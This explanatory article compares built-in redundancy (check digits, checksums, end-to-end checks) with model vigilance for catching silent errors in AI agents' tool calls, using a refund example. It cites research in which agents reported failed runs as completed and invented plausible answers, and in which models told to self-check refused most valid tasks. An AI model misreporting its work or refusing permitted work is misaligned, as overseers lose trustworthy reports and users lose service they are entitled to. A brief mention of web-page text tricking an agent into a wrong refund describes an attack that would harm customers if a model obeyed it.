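# Structural redundancy versus model vigilance as a safeguard for agent actions

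## Silent errors in agent actions and the two ways to catch them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Companies use agents to write code, search databases and answer customers, and some can also send messages, change records and pay out money.

An action of this kind can go wrong without any error message. For example, the agent sends a well-formed request, the program accepts it, and the money goes to the wrong customer. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong value or action that arrives in the right format with nothing to mark it as wrong. A loud error comes with a visible sign of failure, such as a timeout or a reply that no such order exists. Loud errors are easier to handle. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that people and programs later in the process can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable",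 but not from an invented answer that looks real.

The two broad ways to catch silent errors are structural redundancy and vigilance. Structural redundancy is extra information or rules that designers build into the environment so that many errors produce something detectably invalid. For example, a fixed formula determines the last digit of a payment card number from the other digits, so most typing mistakes produce an invalid number. Vigilance is the model noticing signs that something is wrong and acting on them.

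### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text, so to do anything else it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 4417". An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the requested tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment at each step. The harness runs that loop and, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, controls when it stops.

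Everything the agent reads from its tools or does with them passes through the harness, so the harness is a natural place for checks. A gate is a check that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect.

### One refund, four places for an error

Suppose a customer, Maria Lopez, writes to an online shop. Last week she bought a kettle and some mugs, and the kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up her orders, finds the right one, and copies its number, 4417, into a request to refund the kettle. The harness passes the request to the payment program, which pays her £40.

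A silent error can start with the tool's answer. For example, the agent might ask for Maria's orders from last week but get the name of the date filter slightly wrong. The order service then ignores the filter and returns every order she ever placed, with an old toaster at the top. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one such filter without a warning, and the resulting counts were up to 691 times too large.

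A tool can also drift from what its users expect. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a profile tool that used to label a football fan's interest as "local sports" but, after an update, returns "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned fan tokens. They define a silent error as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters for the task, yet is plausible, fits the expected format and carries no failure signal. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses a wider definition that also covers incomplete answers that aren't marked as incomplete. For example, if the order service returns only the first ten orders, this does little harm until the agent concludes that there are no others.

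The agent may choose the wrong record even with a correct answer in front of it. For example, the shop may have two customers called Maria Lopez, both with kettles. Refunding the wrong one is a wrong-record error, meaning the right operation on a valid but unintended target. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) ran 60 office tasks on five models. The models never picked the wrong tool, but when they had to act immediately, they hit the wrong person, file or event in 24 to 26% of runs. These figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use, because Babu and Indukuri built many of the tasks to be confusable, and some had no single right target.

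An agent can also choose a value but copy it incorrectly, for example by choosing order 4417 and writing 4471. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a GPT model that had to submit a bibliography and gave its identifier as "cset_filtered_61" instead of "cites_filtered_v3", the one in the task data. The wrong identifier looks just as plausible, and the neighbouring identifier in the data ended in 61. In *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a small model copied the user's "Serena Williams" into its tool call as "Serrena Williams".

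Finally, the agent may write the right call but the program may receive a different one. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this path for shell commands, the typed instructions with which coding agents run programs. It identifies five hand-overs, at each of which one piece of software writes the command out and another reads it in. Quotation marks can vanish, two backslashes can become one, and a long command can lose its end. In recorded work sessions on Windows, the command tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When backslashes were damaged, the wrong action ran without any reported error about four times in five.

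Whether commands are altered depends heavily on the set-up. On Linux, four harnesses that passed each command to the shell as a single argument did not alter any commands. A refund request would normally travel as structured data, which leaves less room for damage but doesn't rule it out. Yang and colleagues found a file tool on Windows that wrote a file named "a:b" into a hidden part of file "a" and reported success. In Maria's case, the path might drop the field that limits the refund to the kettle, and the program would then refund the mugs as well.

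### What redundancy and vigilance would each do

The table shows how each safeguard might catch the error in Maria's refund. A checksum (last row) is a short code calculated from a whole message.

| Where the error enters | What goes wrong | Structural redundancy | Vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's answer | The lookup ignores the date filter and returns an old toaster order | A rule rejects any returned order from outside the requested week | The model sees a toaster where it expected a kettle |
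| The choice of record | The agent picks the other Maria Lopez | The harness compares the email address on the order with the one that sent the complaint | The model sees that two customers fit and asks which one is writing |
| The copying | 4417 becomes 4471 | A check digit in the order number makes most such slips invalid | The model rereads the number before sending the request |
| The path to the program | The limit to one item drops out | The program returns a checksum of what it received, and the harness compares it with a checksum of the original call | The model looks up the order afterwards and sees that the refund is too large |

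The entries are less secure than they look, because redundancy covers only what somebody thought to encode, and the extra information has to come from an independent source. If the refund tool asks the agent for an order number and an email address, and the agent takes both from the wrong record, the two will still match. A rule can also look relevant but fail to catch the harmful action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined whether a harness that refused to repeat an earlier successful call could have stopped harmful actions that agents took while recovering from a failure. In each of the six recoveries that changed the wrong thing, the rule would have missed at least one harmful call, because the call to the wrong order or record was the first of its kind.

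Vigilance has no such fixed list, so a model can react to a photograph of a toaster even if no programmer wrote a rule about photographs. But the model can judge only the information it receives. When a service ignores a filter and returns a single number, the reply is internally consistent, and Dip and colleagues note that only further queries can expose the fault. Damage on the path from model to program is even harder to see, because the transcript shows the call as the model wrote it, not as the program received it. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge 102 failed commands from such transcripts. Even though these failures had produced error messages, it blamed the agent's model for 97 of them, when the path had caused 56.

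Designers can also remove the opportunity for an error instead of detecting it. Anthropic found that its coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that depend on the current folder) after moving to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Choosing identifiers is harder. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, its models retrieve items more precisely when they work with meaningful names instead of long random codes. But names are often not unique, as the two Marias show. Giving both a name and a number, known as a redundant identifier, helps with both problems. Code can check that the two match, and the model can notice if they don't.

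### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

Catching an error takes three steps. Detection means finding out that something is wrong. Decision means choosing whether to look the order up again, ask Maria, pass the case to a member of staff, or go ahead anyway. Enforcement means making that choice hold, even if the agent proposes the same refund again.

Under pure vigilance, the model does all of this itself. A gate can do all of it in code. In the bibliography case, the evaluator detected the wrong identifier and blocked the submission before it ran. Many systems split the work. They use code to detect the problem and add a warning to the tool result, then leave the rest to the model.

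That arrangement can detect errors well and still not stop agents from reporting them. Dip and colleagues gave agents counting questions while the data service silently misread part of each request. A second model, which saw the results of a consistency test, flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of those flagged. When a plain warning came with the result, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but they still gave a number. A line in the prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" helped some models much more than others. All seven models in this comparison had openly available weights. Newer commercial models responded better to warnings, though not consistently.

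A model can notice a wrong value, call the original tool again and still fail the task. When the models that Zhang and colleagues tested noticed a wrong value, they completed the task in 66% of cases if they called the tool again, and in 39% if they did not. In some of the runs that failed despite the second call, the model retrieved usable evidence and then replaced it with its own assumption.

### Measuring a safeguard

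The obvious measure is the share of errors that a safeguard misses. On its own it is misleading, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, and 20 of them contain a silent error. A safeguard that flags every refund misses no errors, but it also delays the 980 correct refunds and gives staff 1,000 cases to review. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work. A second safeguard catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct refunds, or 49. It looks worse if only missed errors are counted, because it misses 10% of them. But 931 correct refunds go out without delay, and staff have 67 cases to review, which takes a little over three hours. Most of those 67 flags are still false because errors are rare.

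A fair comparison therefore also needs to measure at least false alarms, the share of tasks that the agent still completes, and overhead. Measuring false alarms requires a baseline from runs in which nothing is wrong. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had worked normally, so part of any detection rate may reflect a general tendency to report problems. Overhead includes extra model calls, extra queries, delay, and extra questions to the customer. Anthropic recommends recording accuracy together with running time, the number of tool calls, and the amount of text the model processes.

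Two studies tested safeguards that looked safe because they stopped nearly everything. When Dip and colleagues told three commercial models to run the consistency test themselves, wrong answers under silent faults fell to 4.5%. But on tasks with no fault, correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly refused to answer. The gates that Babu and Indukuri tested stopped every wrong-record action, but task completion dropped from 74% to between 26% and 32%. Some of that drop was proper caution, since a few tasks could not be completed without asking. Even when asking on those tasks counted as a success, the success rate was only 34 to 40%.

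Anyone counting silent errors also has to check the outcome, not just the agent's report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the database contains a reservation. In tests by Yang and colleagues built around commands prone to causing damage, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

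### Accidents and attacks

A wrong value can also be deliberate. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests mistaken tool calls, such as a wrong parameter value, separately from tool responses into which an attacker has inserted text. The distinction matters especially for redundancy, because a check digit will usually catch a copying error, but an attacker who knows the formula can calculate a false order number that passes. Dip and colleagues note a similar limit in their own consistency tests, which a service can defeat by returning false counts that agree with one another.

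The following sections deal mainly with accidents. To prevent them, a designer can put effort into order numbers, second identifiers and gates, or into models that notice more and act on what they notice. How far to rely on each depends on the errors that agents make and the correct actions that a safeguard would delay.

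## What coding theory guarantees and what it cannot

Check digits are an old form of structural redundancy, and mathematicians can calculate quite exactly which errors they catch. They do this using coding theory, the study of how to add symbols to a message so that errors show up. In *Error Detecting Decimal Codes* (1969), Verhoeff applied the theory to numbers that people write and type, and tested more than forty schemes on real errors from a Dutch payment office.

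### Three outcomes of a wrong number

A miscopied account number can belong to another customer, an error Verhoeff calls fatal because the payment may go to the wrong person. It can be correctly formed but unassigned, in which case a lookup finds no account. Or it can break the bank's rule for forming account numbers, in which case a program can reject it without a lookup.

Most misspellings of a name are not names themselves, so a reader can spot "Serrena Williams", but any change to a number makes another number. The designer of a code gives numbers similar protection by declaring some of them invalid, chosen so that the most likely errors produce an invalid number.

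### The errors in Verhoeff's sample

Verhoeff's main sample holds 22,733 pairs, each a correct number and the wrong one that somebody wrote instead. In the largest group, 12,112 pairs, both numbers had six digits. A single digit was wrong in 9,574 of these pairs (79%), and two neighbouring digits were swapped in another 1,237 (10%), as when 4417 becomes 4471.

Several rarer types of error have their own names. In a twin error, a pair of equal digits becomes a different pair of equal digits, so 22 becomes 55. In a jump swap, two digits trade places across a third, so 417 becomes 714. A jump twin error changes two equal digits on either side of a third, so 474 becomes 272. Phonetic errors involve numbers that sound alike, such as 13 and 30.

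People made more mistakes towards the end of a number. The last digit accounted for 2,854 of the single-digit errors and the first for 722. Verhoeff's tentative explanation is that people write from left to right and have to remember the last digits longest.

In 2,343 cases in the full sample, somebody left out one digit. Verhoeff excluded these cases from the tests of six-digit codes. If every valid number has the same length, a program can catch all of these errors by counting the digits. The payment office used numbers of different lengths, so it did not have this protection.

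In the sample, one wrong pair occurs 89 times, and people often confused 7 and 9, probably because the Dutch words "zeven" and "negen" sound similar. Agents may make a different mix of errors, but the same method of calculation applies to any mix.

### The Luhn check, worked by hand

Hans Peter Luhn, an IBM researcher, devised one of the most widely used check digits. His patent, *Computer for Verifying Numbers* (Luhn, 1960), covers a small hand-operated device for calculating it. According to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*, virtually all credit cards carry this digit, as do Canadian social insurance numbers and mobile phone serial numbers.

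Suppose the online shop adds a Luhn digit to Maria's order number, 4417. The calculation doubles every second digit from right to left, starting with the last. If doubling gives a two-digit result, the calculation adds those digits together.

- 7 doubles to 14, and 1 + 4 = 5.
- 1 stays 1.
- 4 doubles to 8.
- 4 stays 4.

The sum is 5 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 18. The check digit is 2, the amount needed to reach the next multiple of ten, so the full order number is 44172.

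If the agent then writes 44712, the payment program repeats the calculation without doubling the check digit and gets 2 + 2 + 7 + 8 + 4 = 23. Because 23 is not a multiple of ten, the program rejects the number.

The check catches every error in a single digit. Doubling turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different, so changing one digit shifts the sum by 1 to 9 and it is no longer a multiple of ten.

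The check catches 88 of the 90 possible swaps of neighbouring digits, missing only 09 written as 90 and the reverse. Let d(x) be the result of doubling x. Swapping neighbours a and b changes their contribution from d(a) + b to d(b) + a. The check misses the swap only if these two sums end in the same digit, which happens when d(a) − a and d(b) − b differ by a multiple of ten. Ignoring multiples of ten, d(x) − x for the digits 0 to 9 is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 0, so only 0 and 9 share a value.

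No other rearrangement of the digits would close this gap. To catch every swap, the ten differences would all have to be different, so they would be the digits 0 to 9 in some order and add up to 45. But d only reorders the digits, so the differences must add up to a multiple of ten, which 45 is not. Verhoeff proved a general version of this result, and it explains why some earlier authors believed that no single decimal digit could catch all single-digit errors and all swaps.

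### How much of the sample Luhn covers

Luhn misses some types of error far more often than others. It misses every jump swap, because it treats digits two places apart the same way. It also misses some twin errors. *A new check digit algorithm using the dihedral group* gives the example of 22 and 55, which both contribute 6 to the sum. The table applies Verhoeff's theoretical miss rates to the numbers in the sample.

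| Type of error | Number in sample | Share that Luhn misses | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit wrong | 9,574 | 0% | 0 |
| Neighbours swapped | 1,237 | 2.2% | 27.5 |
| Jump swap | 99 | 100% | 99 |
| Twin | 67 | 6.7% | 4.5 |
| Phonetic | 59 | 12.5% | 7.4 |
| Jump twin | 35 | 11.1% | 3.9 |
| Other errors in two digits | 373 | 10% | 37.3 |
| Three or more digits wrong | 668 | 10% | 66.8 |

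The expected total is about 246 misses, or 2.0% of all errors. This assumes that within each type all digit combinations are equally common, and that the errors in the last two rows pass by chance one time in ten. Verhoeff ran the code on the actual errors and found 219 misses, or 1.8%. The assumptions therefore slightly overestimate the misses, but Luhn catches about 98% of this sample either way. Jump swaps make up almost half of what it misses.

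### Mod 11, mod 97 and Verhoeff's own codes

A mod 11 code multiplies each digit by a weight that depends on its position, and sets the check digit so that the products add up to a multiple of 11. If two different digits a and b trade places, the sum changes by (a − b) times the difference between their weights. If the weights are different numbers from 1 to 10, neither factor is divisible by 11. Because 11 is prime, their product isn't either, so the check catches the swap. It catches any single wrong digit for the same reason.

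The drawback is that the check value is sometimes 10, which doesn't fit in one digit. Some systems write an X in this case, and others don't issue such numbers, which loses about one number in eleven. A third solution, writing 0 for both 0 and 10, makes the code much weaker. In Verhoeff's test, the best mod 11 code missed 93 of the 12,112 errors, but 323 with this shortcut, more than Luhn. Such mistakes seem to have been common. The international standards body ISO explains in *Information technology — Security techniques — Check character systems* (2003) that it created a standard partly because few of the existing systems had been thoroughly verified mathematically and several had serious defects.

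One of the standard's systems, mod 97, protects international bank account numbers (IBANs). It uses two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, with its letters converted to digits, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Because 97 is also prime, the argument about swaps applies here too. Atractor's *Type of errors detected by NIB scheme*, which analyses the Portuguese bank number, shows that such a code catches every single-digit error and every swap of two digits, adjacent or not. In Verhoeff's sample, that would leave about 1,200 other errors. If one in 97 of these passed by chance, the code would miss about a dozen.

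Verhoeff found a way to catch all single errors and all swaps with one ordinary decimal digit. The impossibility proof above depends on addition, where the order of the terms makes no difference. Verhoeff replaced addition with the movements of a regular pentagon, where the order does matter. Turning the pentagon and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it and then turning it. Each of the ten digits stands for one of the ten movements, and the code combines them one after another. India's identity number, Aadhaar, ends in a Verhoeff check digit, according to the documentation of stdnum, a software library for identification numbers.

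The table compares the codes in Verhoeff's tests. Its last column leaves out single-digit errors, which all these codes catch, and counts each repeated error only once.

| Code | Swaps of neighbours missed | Missed of all 12,112 errors | Missed of 2,136 distinct errors in several digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of digits | All | 1,470 | 1,302 |
| Luhn | 09 and 90 | 219 | 201 |
| Verhoeff, version in general use | None | 228 | 104 |
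| Verhoeff, best version | None | 106 | 86 |
| Mod 11, best weights | None | 93 | 73 |

The version of Verhoeff's code that came into general use misses slightly more errors than Luhn on the full sample, although it misses only about half as many distinct errors, because a few of the errors it misses happened to be repeated often. The same could happen with any code in an office where one mistake keeps recurring, such as a misprint on a bill.

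A single check digit that catches all single errors, swaps, twin errors and jump errors may not exist for numbers of practical length. Verhoeff found three-digit codes that catch them all. In *A Permutation-Free Length 3 Decimal Check Digit Code*, Dunning (2025) constructed one that also catches any rearrangement of the digits. But a four-digit code with Verhoeff's properties would require ten three-digit codes that have those properties and share no numbers, and Dunning writes that apparently not even two such codes are known.

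### Hamming distance

The guarantees for single digits follow from a general idea, the distance between two code words, which Hamming (1950) defined in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* as the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 4417 and 4418 have a distance of 1, so one wrong digit can turn one into the other. With their Luhn digits they become 44172 and 44180, which have a distance of 2.

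The number of errors a code can detect or correct depends on d, the smallest distance between any two valid words. Changing up to d − 1 symbols cannot turn one valid word into another, so the code detects all such errors. Correcting the same number of errors requires a larger d, because the correct word must still be closer to the received word than any other valid word is. A code can correct any t wrong symbols only if d is at least 2t + 1.

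| Smallest distance | What the code can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Detects one wrong symbol |
| 3 | Corrects one, or detects two |
| 4 | Corrects one and also detects two |
| 5 | Corrects two, or corrects one and detects three, or detects four |

The Luhn checksum has a minimum distance of 2, so it is guaranteed to detect only single-digit errors. Swapping two adjacent digits changes both of them, so this guarantee doesn't cover swaps. Luhn still catches nearly all of them because its designer built it to detect that error.

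Hamming had a practical reason for wanting machines to correct errors as well as detect them. Two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, a US Army test site, contained 8,900 relays, and two or three of these failed each day. The machines detected the failures, so they produced no wrong results, but when they ran unattended at night or over a weekend, a detected failure often stopped the calculation. An unattended agent may also stop when an order number is rejected, so its designers may be tempted to let the software repair the number.

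Repairing an error can introduce a new one. In a simple code, the sender repeats each binary digit three times, so the only valid words are 000 and 111. The receiver picks whichever is closer to the word that arrived. If two errors turn 000 into 110, the receiver changes it to 111. All three digits are now wrong, but the error is hidden because 111 is a valid word.

The same could happen to Maria's order. Changing one digit of the faulty 44712 can produce five valid numbers: 14712, 47712, 44412, 44792 and 44719. Her real number, 44172, isn't among them, because the agent had swapped two digits. A harness that picked the nearest valid number would turn a detected error into a wrong-record error. Rereading the number from the source is safer. Verhoeff notes that the designers of the Dutch population register limited its automatic correction for this reason. Their code corrects single wrong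 digits but reports swaps without correcting them.

### Unused numbers as protection

Even without a check digit, a wrong number does no harm if nobody holds it. The chance that somebody does depends on density, the share of possible numbers that are in use. If 600,000 of the 1,000,000 six-digit numbers belong to customers, a random wrong number belongs to a customer 60% of the time. If the same 600,000 customers are scattered over 10,000,000 seven-digit numbers, the chance falls to 6%.

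The scattering is essential. If the company hands out the first 600,000 seven-digit numbers in order, from 0000000 to 0599999, a mistake in any of the last five digits always produces another customer's number. Only the first two digits have any protection, and in Verhoeff's sample errors were more common towards the end of a number. Verhoeff recommends shuffling the numbers with a reversible formula, so that a program can undo the shuffle and check whether the original number was in the range issued. *A UID Numbering Scheme* (Kanakia, Nadhamuni and Sarma, 2010), a design proposal for India's identity number, recommended assigning the numbers at random and keeping the density below 5%.

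The company could also use the seventh digit as a check digit. Either way, 600,000 of the 10,000,000 possible numbers are in use. With scattering, about 6% of errors of every type reach a real customer. With a Luhn digit, about 1.8% of errors like those in Verhoeff's sample pass the check, and 60% of these reach a real customer, which makes about 1.1% of all such errors. For completely random errors, the Luhn digit does no better than scattering, because one in ten passes the check and 60% of those reach a real customer, which is again 6%. The advantage of a check digit comes from knowing which errors are likely. A check digit also works where no lookup is possible, for example in a form that a customer fills in offline.

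Each additional check digit cuts the rate for random errors by a factor of ten. With N records and numbers of n + k digits, k of which are check digits, a random wrong number matches a real record with probability N/10ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Adding two check digits to the six-digit customer numbers would reduce the rate to 0.6%, and adding four would reduce it to 0.006%.

### Checksums and random identifiers

A checksum applies the same idea to a whole message or file. A checksum of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so a randomly garbled message has about a 2⁻ᵏ chance of matching the original checksum. That is one in 256 for 8 bits, one in 65,536 for 16 bits and about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

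These figures hold only if the error is random with respect to the formula. Like a plain sum of digits, a checksum that just adds up all the characters misses every swap, however many bits it has, because order doesn't change the total. Good formulas avoid this by making the result depend on each character's position.

Many databases instead protect their records by using only a tiny fraction of the possible identifiers. A random UUID, a common identifier written as 32 letters and digits, contains 122 random bits, giving about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. Even in a database with a billion records, a random wrong UUID matches one of them with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Almost every copying error therefore produces a "no such record" result, although a UUID has no check digit. However, the database catches the error only when it looks up the record. UUIDs are also long and meaningless,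 so some designers give agents short labels to copy instead.

If a copier makes mistakes at a steady rate per symbol, longer strings are more likely to contain an error. At one wrong symbol in a thousand, about 0.6% of six-digit numbers contain an error, but about 3% of 32-character identifiers do. Hamming made the same point about long blocks of bits. If blocks are long enough to average one error each, only 37% arrive intact, and 18% contain exactly two errors, which a single parity bit (a check on whether the number of ones is even) cannot detect. When Verhoeff wrote, almost nothing was known about how much an added check digit raises people's error rate.

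For an agent that issues refunds, this is usually a good tradeoff. A longer identifier causes more errors in total, but nearly all of them are rejected, and the agent can look up the number again, which is easier than undoing a wrong refund. The tradeoff gets worse if the agent responds to a rejection by guessing, or if each rejection stops a long unattended task.

A failed check on a long message also gives little information about the fault. Verhoeff compares it to learning that a book contains an error. A failed checksum over a whole tool call shows only that something in the call changed, whereas a failed check digit in the order number shows that the error is in that number.

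### Errors that no code can catch

All the percentages so far refer to errors in copying a number. If a person chooses the wrong number and copies it correctly, the check digit is correct too. Verhoeff calls such errors immune. Refunding the other Maria Lopez is an error of this kind, because her order number is also valid.

Immune errors limit how much a better code can achieve. Verhoeff gives the example of a system with 100 errors a day, 50 of them immune. One check digit that catches 90% of the others reduces the undetected errors from 100 to 55. A second digit doubles the overhead but reduces them only to 50.5. If 90 of the 100 errors were immune, even a perfect code would leave those 90 undetected. Verhoeff did not know what share of the errors in the payment data were immune, so the 98% for Luhn cannot be read as the share of all wrong payments that the check would prevent.

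A code can catch one type of wrong choice. People sometimes enter a valid number of the wrong kind, such as a telephone number in place of an account number. Verhoeff suggests that two systems with many common customers use codes that have no numbers in common. For example, the shop could choose check digits so that the Luhn sum ends in 0 for order numbers and in 5 for customer numbers. The system would then always reject a customer number that an agent put in the order field. Many modern systems use a prefix such as "ord" or "cus" for the same purpose.

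If an agent mistakes one order for another of the same kind, no code within the order number can detect the error. Catching it takes independent information, such as the email address Maria wrote from.

### Deliberate changes

Check digits and ordinary checksums protect against accidental errors. The formulas are usually public, so anyone can change a message and calculate a matching checksum. With Luhn, an attacker can simply guess, because one random number in ten passes. Kanakia and colleagues state that the check digit in the Indian identity number does nothing to prevent guessing. They rely instead on low density, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible numbers are assigned.

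Low density works better against accidents than against attackers, though. A commentary on the Indian design, *UID Numbering Scheme*, calculates that with 1.2 billion numbers issued out of 100 billion, one in 83 belongs to somebody. That is good protection against careless typing, but an attacker with a computer can try 83 numbers in a moment, so the commentary concludes that nobody should treat the numbers as secret.

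Protection against tampering requires a secret. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the code depends on both the key and the message. An attacker without the key can change the message but cannot produce the matching code. In a digital signature scheme, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

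Both methods prove that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the message is right. If text on a web page tricks an agent into requesting a refund to a stranger's account, and the harness signs the request, the signature is still valid.

### Where protection begins and ends

A check can detect only errors introduced after one program computes it and before another verifies it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) developed this observation into a principle for designing computer networks.

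The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, splits it into packets and sends them over the network. Computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A disk can return wrong data, a program can copy data incorrectly, a memory chip can fail, the network can lose a packet, and either computer can crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the packet loss.

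Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend a check at the ends. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. After the transfer, computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If it matches the stored checksum, the transfer is complete. If not, A starts over. The check covers all the steps in between, including ones the designers didn't think of.

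Checking data on each leg of its journey can miss errors introduced between legs, as happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several local networks there were connected by gateways, computers that pass data from one network to the next. A checksum protected the data on each leg, and programmers assumed that this made the whole journey safe. But the data was unprotected inside the gateways, and one of them developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million. Over time it damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

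Checks along the way can still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. It therefore makes sense for the network to resend lost packets, so that the whole transfer need not be repeated after each failure. Saltzer and colleagues regard such measures as performance improvements, not as replacements for the check at the ends.

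An agent's tool call goes through a similar chain. If the harness calculates a checksum over the finished call and the payment program verifies it, the check covers only the path between those two programs. If the model wrote 4471 by mistake, the call would still pass, because the checksum was calculated after the error.

A check digit in the order number covers a longer stretch. The shop's database creates the digit when Maria places her order, and the payment program can verify it just before it pays, so it covers the lookup, the model's copying and the transfer to the payment program. But the digit protects only the order number. If the field that limits the refund to the kettle is lost on the way, the check digit still matches, so the shop needs the checksum as well.

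The check digit protects a shorter stretch if any program along the way recalculates it. For example, a tool might accept order numbers without the check digit and add it automatically, giving even a wrong number a valid digit. A model that receives the message "invalid check digit" could do the same, since the Luhn formula is public and easy to apply. The error message should therefore direct the agent back to the original record, and the harness should reject any number the agent hasn't retrieved from that record.

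The principle also applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, an early computer network, sent a confirmation whenever it delivered a message, but Saltzer and colleagues write that this was of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could provide. Similarly, a reply from the payment service that it has accepted a request does not show that Maria got £40.

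Repeated requests cause a related problem. A network can detect and discard a duplicate packet, but if a program gets no answer and sends its request again, the network treats the two requests as different messages. Only the application can identify both as requests for the same refund. A payment program can prevent a double refund if the harness gives each intended refund its own request number and reuses that number for every retry.

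## Which errors agents make

The Luhn digit catches about 98% of the errors in Verhoeff's sample because people mostly get one digit wrong or swap two adjacent digits. Agents may make other mistakes, and there seems to be no similar collection of their errors sorted by which digits changed. The closest is *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, in which Pelgrom and Grahn sorted about 5,500 mistakes that two older models, GPT-4o and ARIA, made when extracting values from text. Sometimes the model picked the wrong piece of information, and sometimes it found the right piece but reported it incorrectly. They attributed a third group to skewed training. A check digit can help only when the model found the right number and then miscopied it.

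Other researchers have measured how often models miscopy text, how much they damage documents they edit, and how often software changes a tool call after the model has written it.

### Copying long lists

Programmers sometimes ask a model to put existing data into code, such as a list of permitted users or the calibration values of a sensor. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* with 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models included versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model received 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and had to write Python code containing all of them. A run was perfect only if every number appeared in the code digit for digit.

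With 100 numbers, 41% of runs were perfect. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded every time, and six of the 11 models never did. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect.

Long lists are harder to copy partly because each number is another chance to make a mistake. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it copies all N numbers correctly with probability qᴺ. Even at q = 0.99, fewer than 1% of 500-number lists would be copied perfectly.

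This doesn't explain gpt-oss-120b's results, however. The model copied about 20,000 numbers in the short lists without a mistake, so its q there was very probably above 0.9998. At that rate, it should have copied more than 90% of the 500-number lists perfectly. Haque and colleagues conclude that q falls as the list gets longer, because the model loses track of which numbers it has already written.

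A limit on output length could also explain much of the failure. In its best runs, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 269 numbers from the list of 300 and 271 from the list of 500. The smaller gpt-oss model reproduced 265 and 259. A fixed limit would cut off the output at about the same point in both lists, but there is no obvious reason this would happen if a model simply lost its place. Haque and colleagues suspect such a limit but could not confirm it because they did not analyse the raw outputs.

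In 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500, the code contained none of the numbers, so a cut-off is a poor explanation for these worst runs. In some of them, the model may have refused the task or reformatted the numbers, which the test counted as missing.

The collapse at 300 numbers is weak evidence about current frontier models, because none of the 11 models tested was at the frontier and the set-up may have caused part of the failure. An agent that issues refunds also copies only a few numbers at a time. For long lists, Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a file and having the model write code that loads it. If the numbers must be in the code, a program can check their count and checksum.

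### Random and repetitive text

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5) to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but sometimes failed badly when the string consisted of long runs of the same letter, or of one letter throughout. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too many, sometimes too few and sometimes nothing.

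The likely reason is that a model copies by matching the last few characters it has written with the same characters in the source, then writing whatever comes next there. In a random string, a short sequence usually occurs only once, so the model can use it to find its place. In a run of 300 b's, the same sequence occurs throughout, and nothing nearby shows where to stop. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests a similar weakness with 1,000-letter strings that repeat a short pattern with occasional changes.

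Most identifiers, such as random order numbers, are the kind of text that models copy best. An order number may contain several zeros in a row, but the run is much shorter than those that caused copying errors. A greater risk may be two order numbers that begin with the same digits. After writing the shared digits, the model could continue with the wrong number, and the result would be a valid order with a correct check digit. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but Haque and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work.

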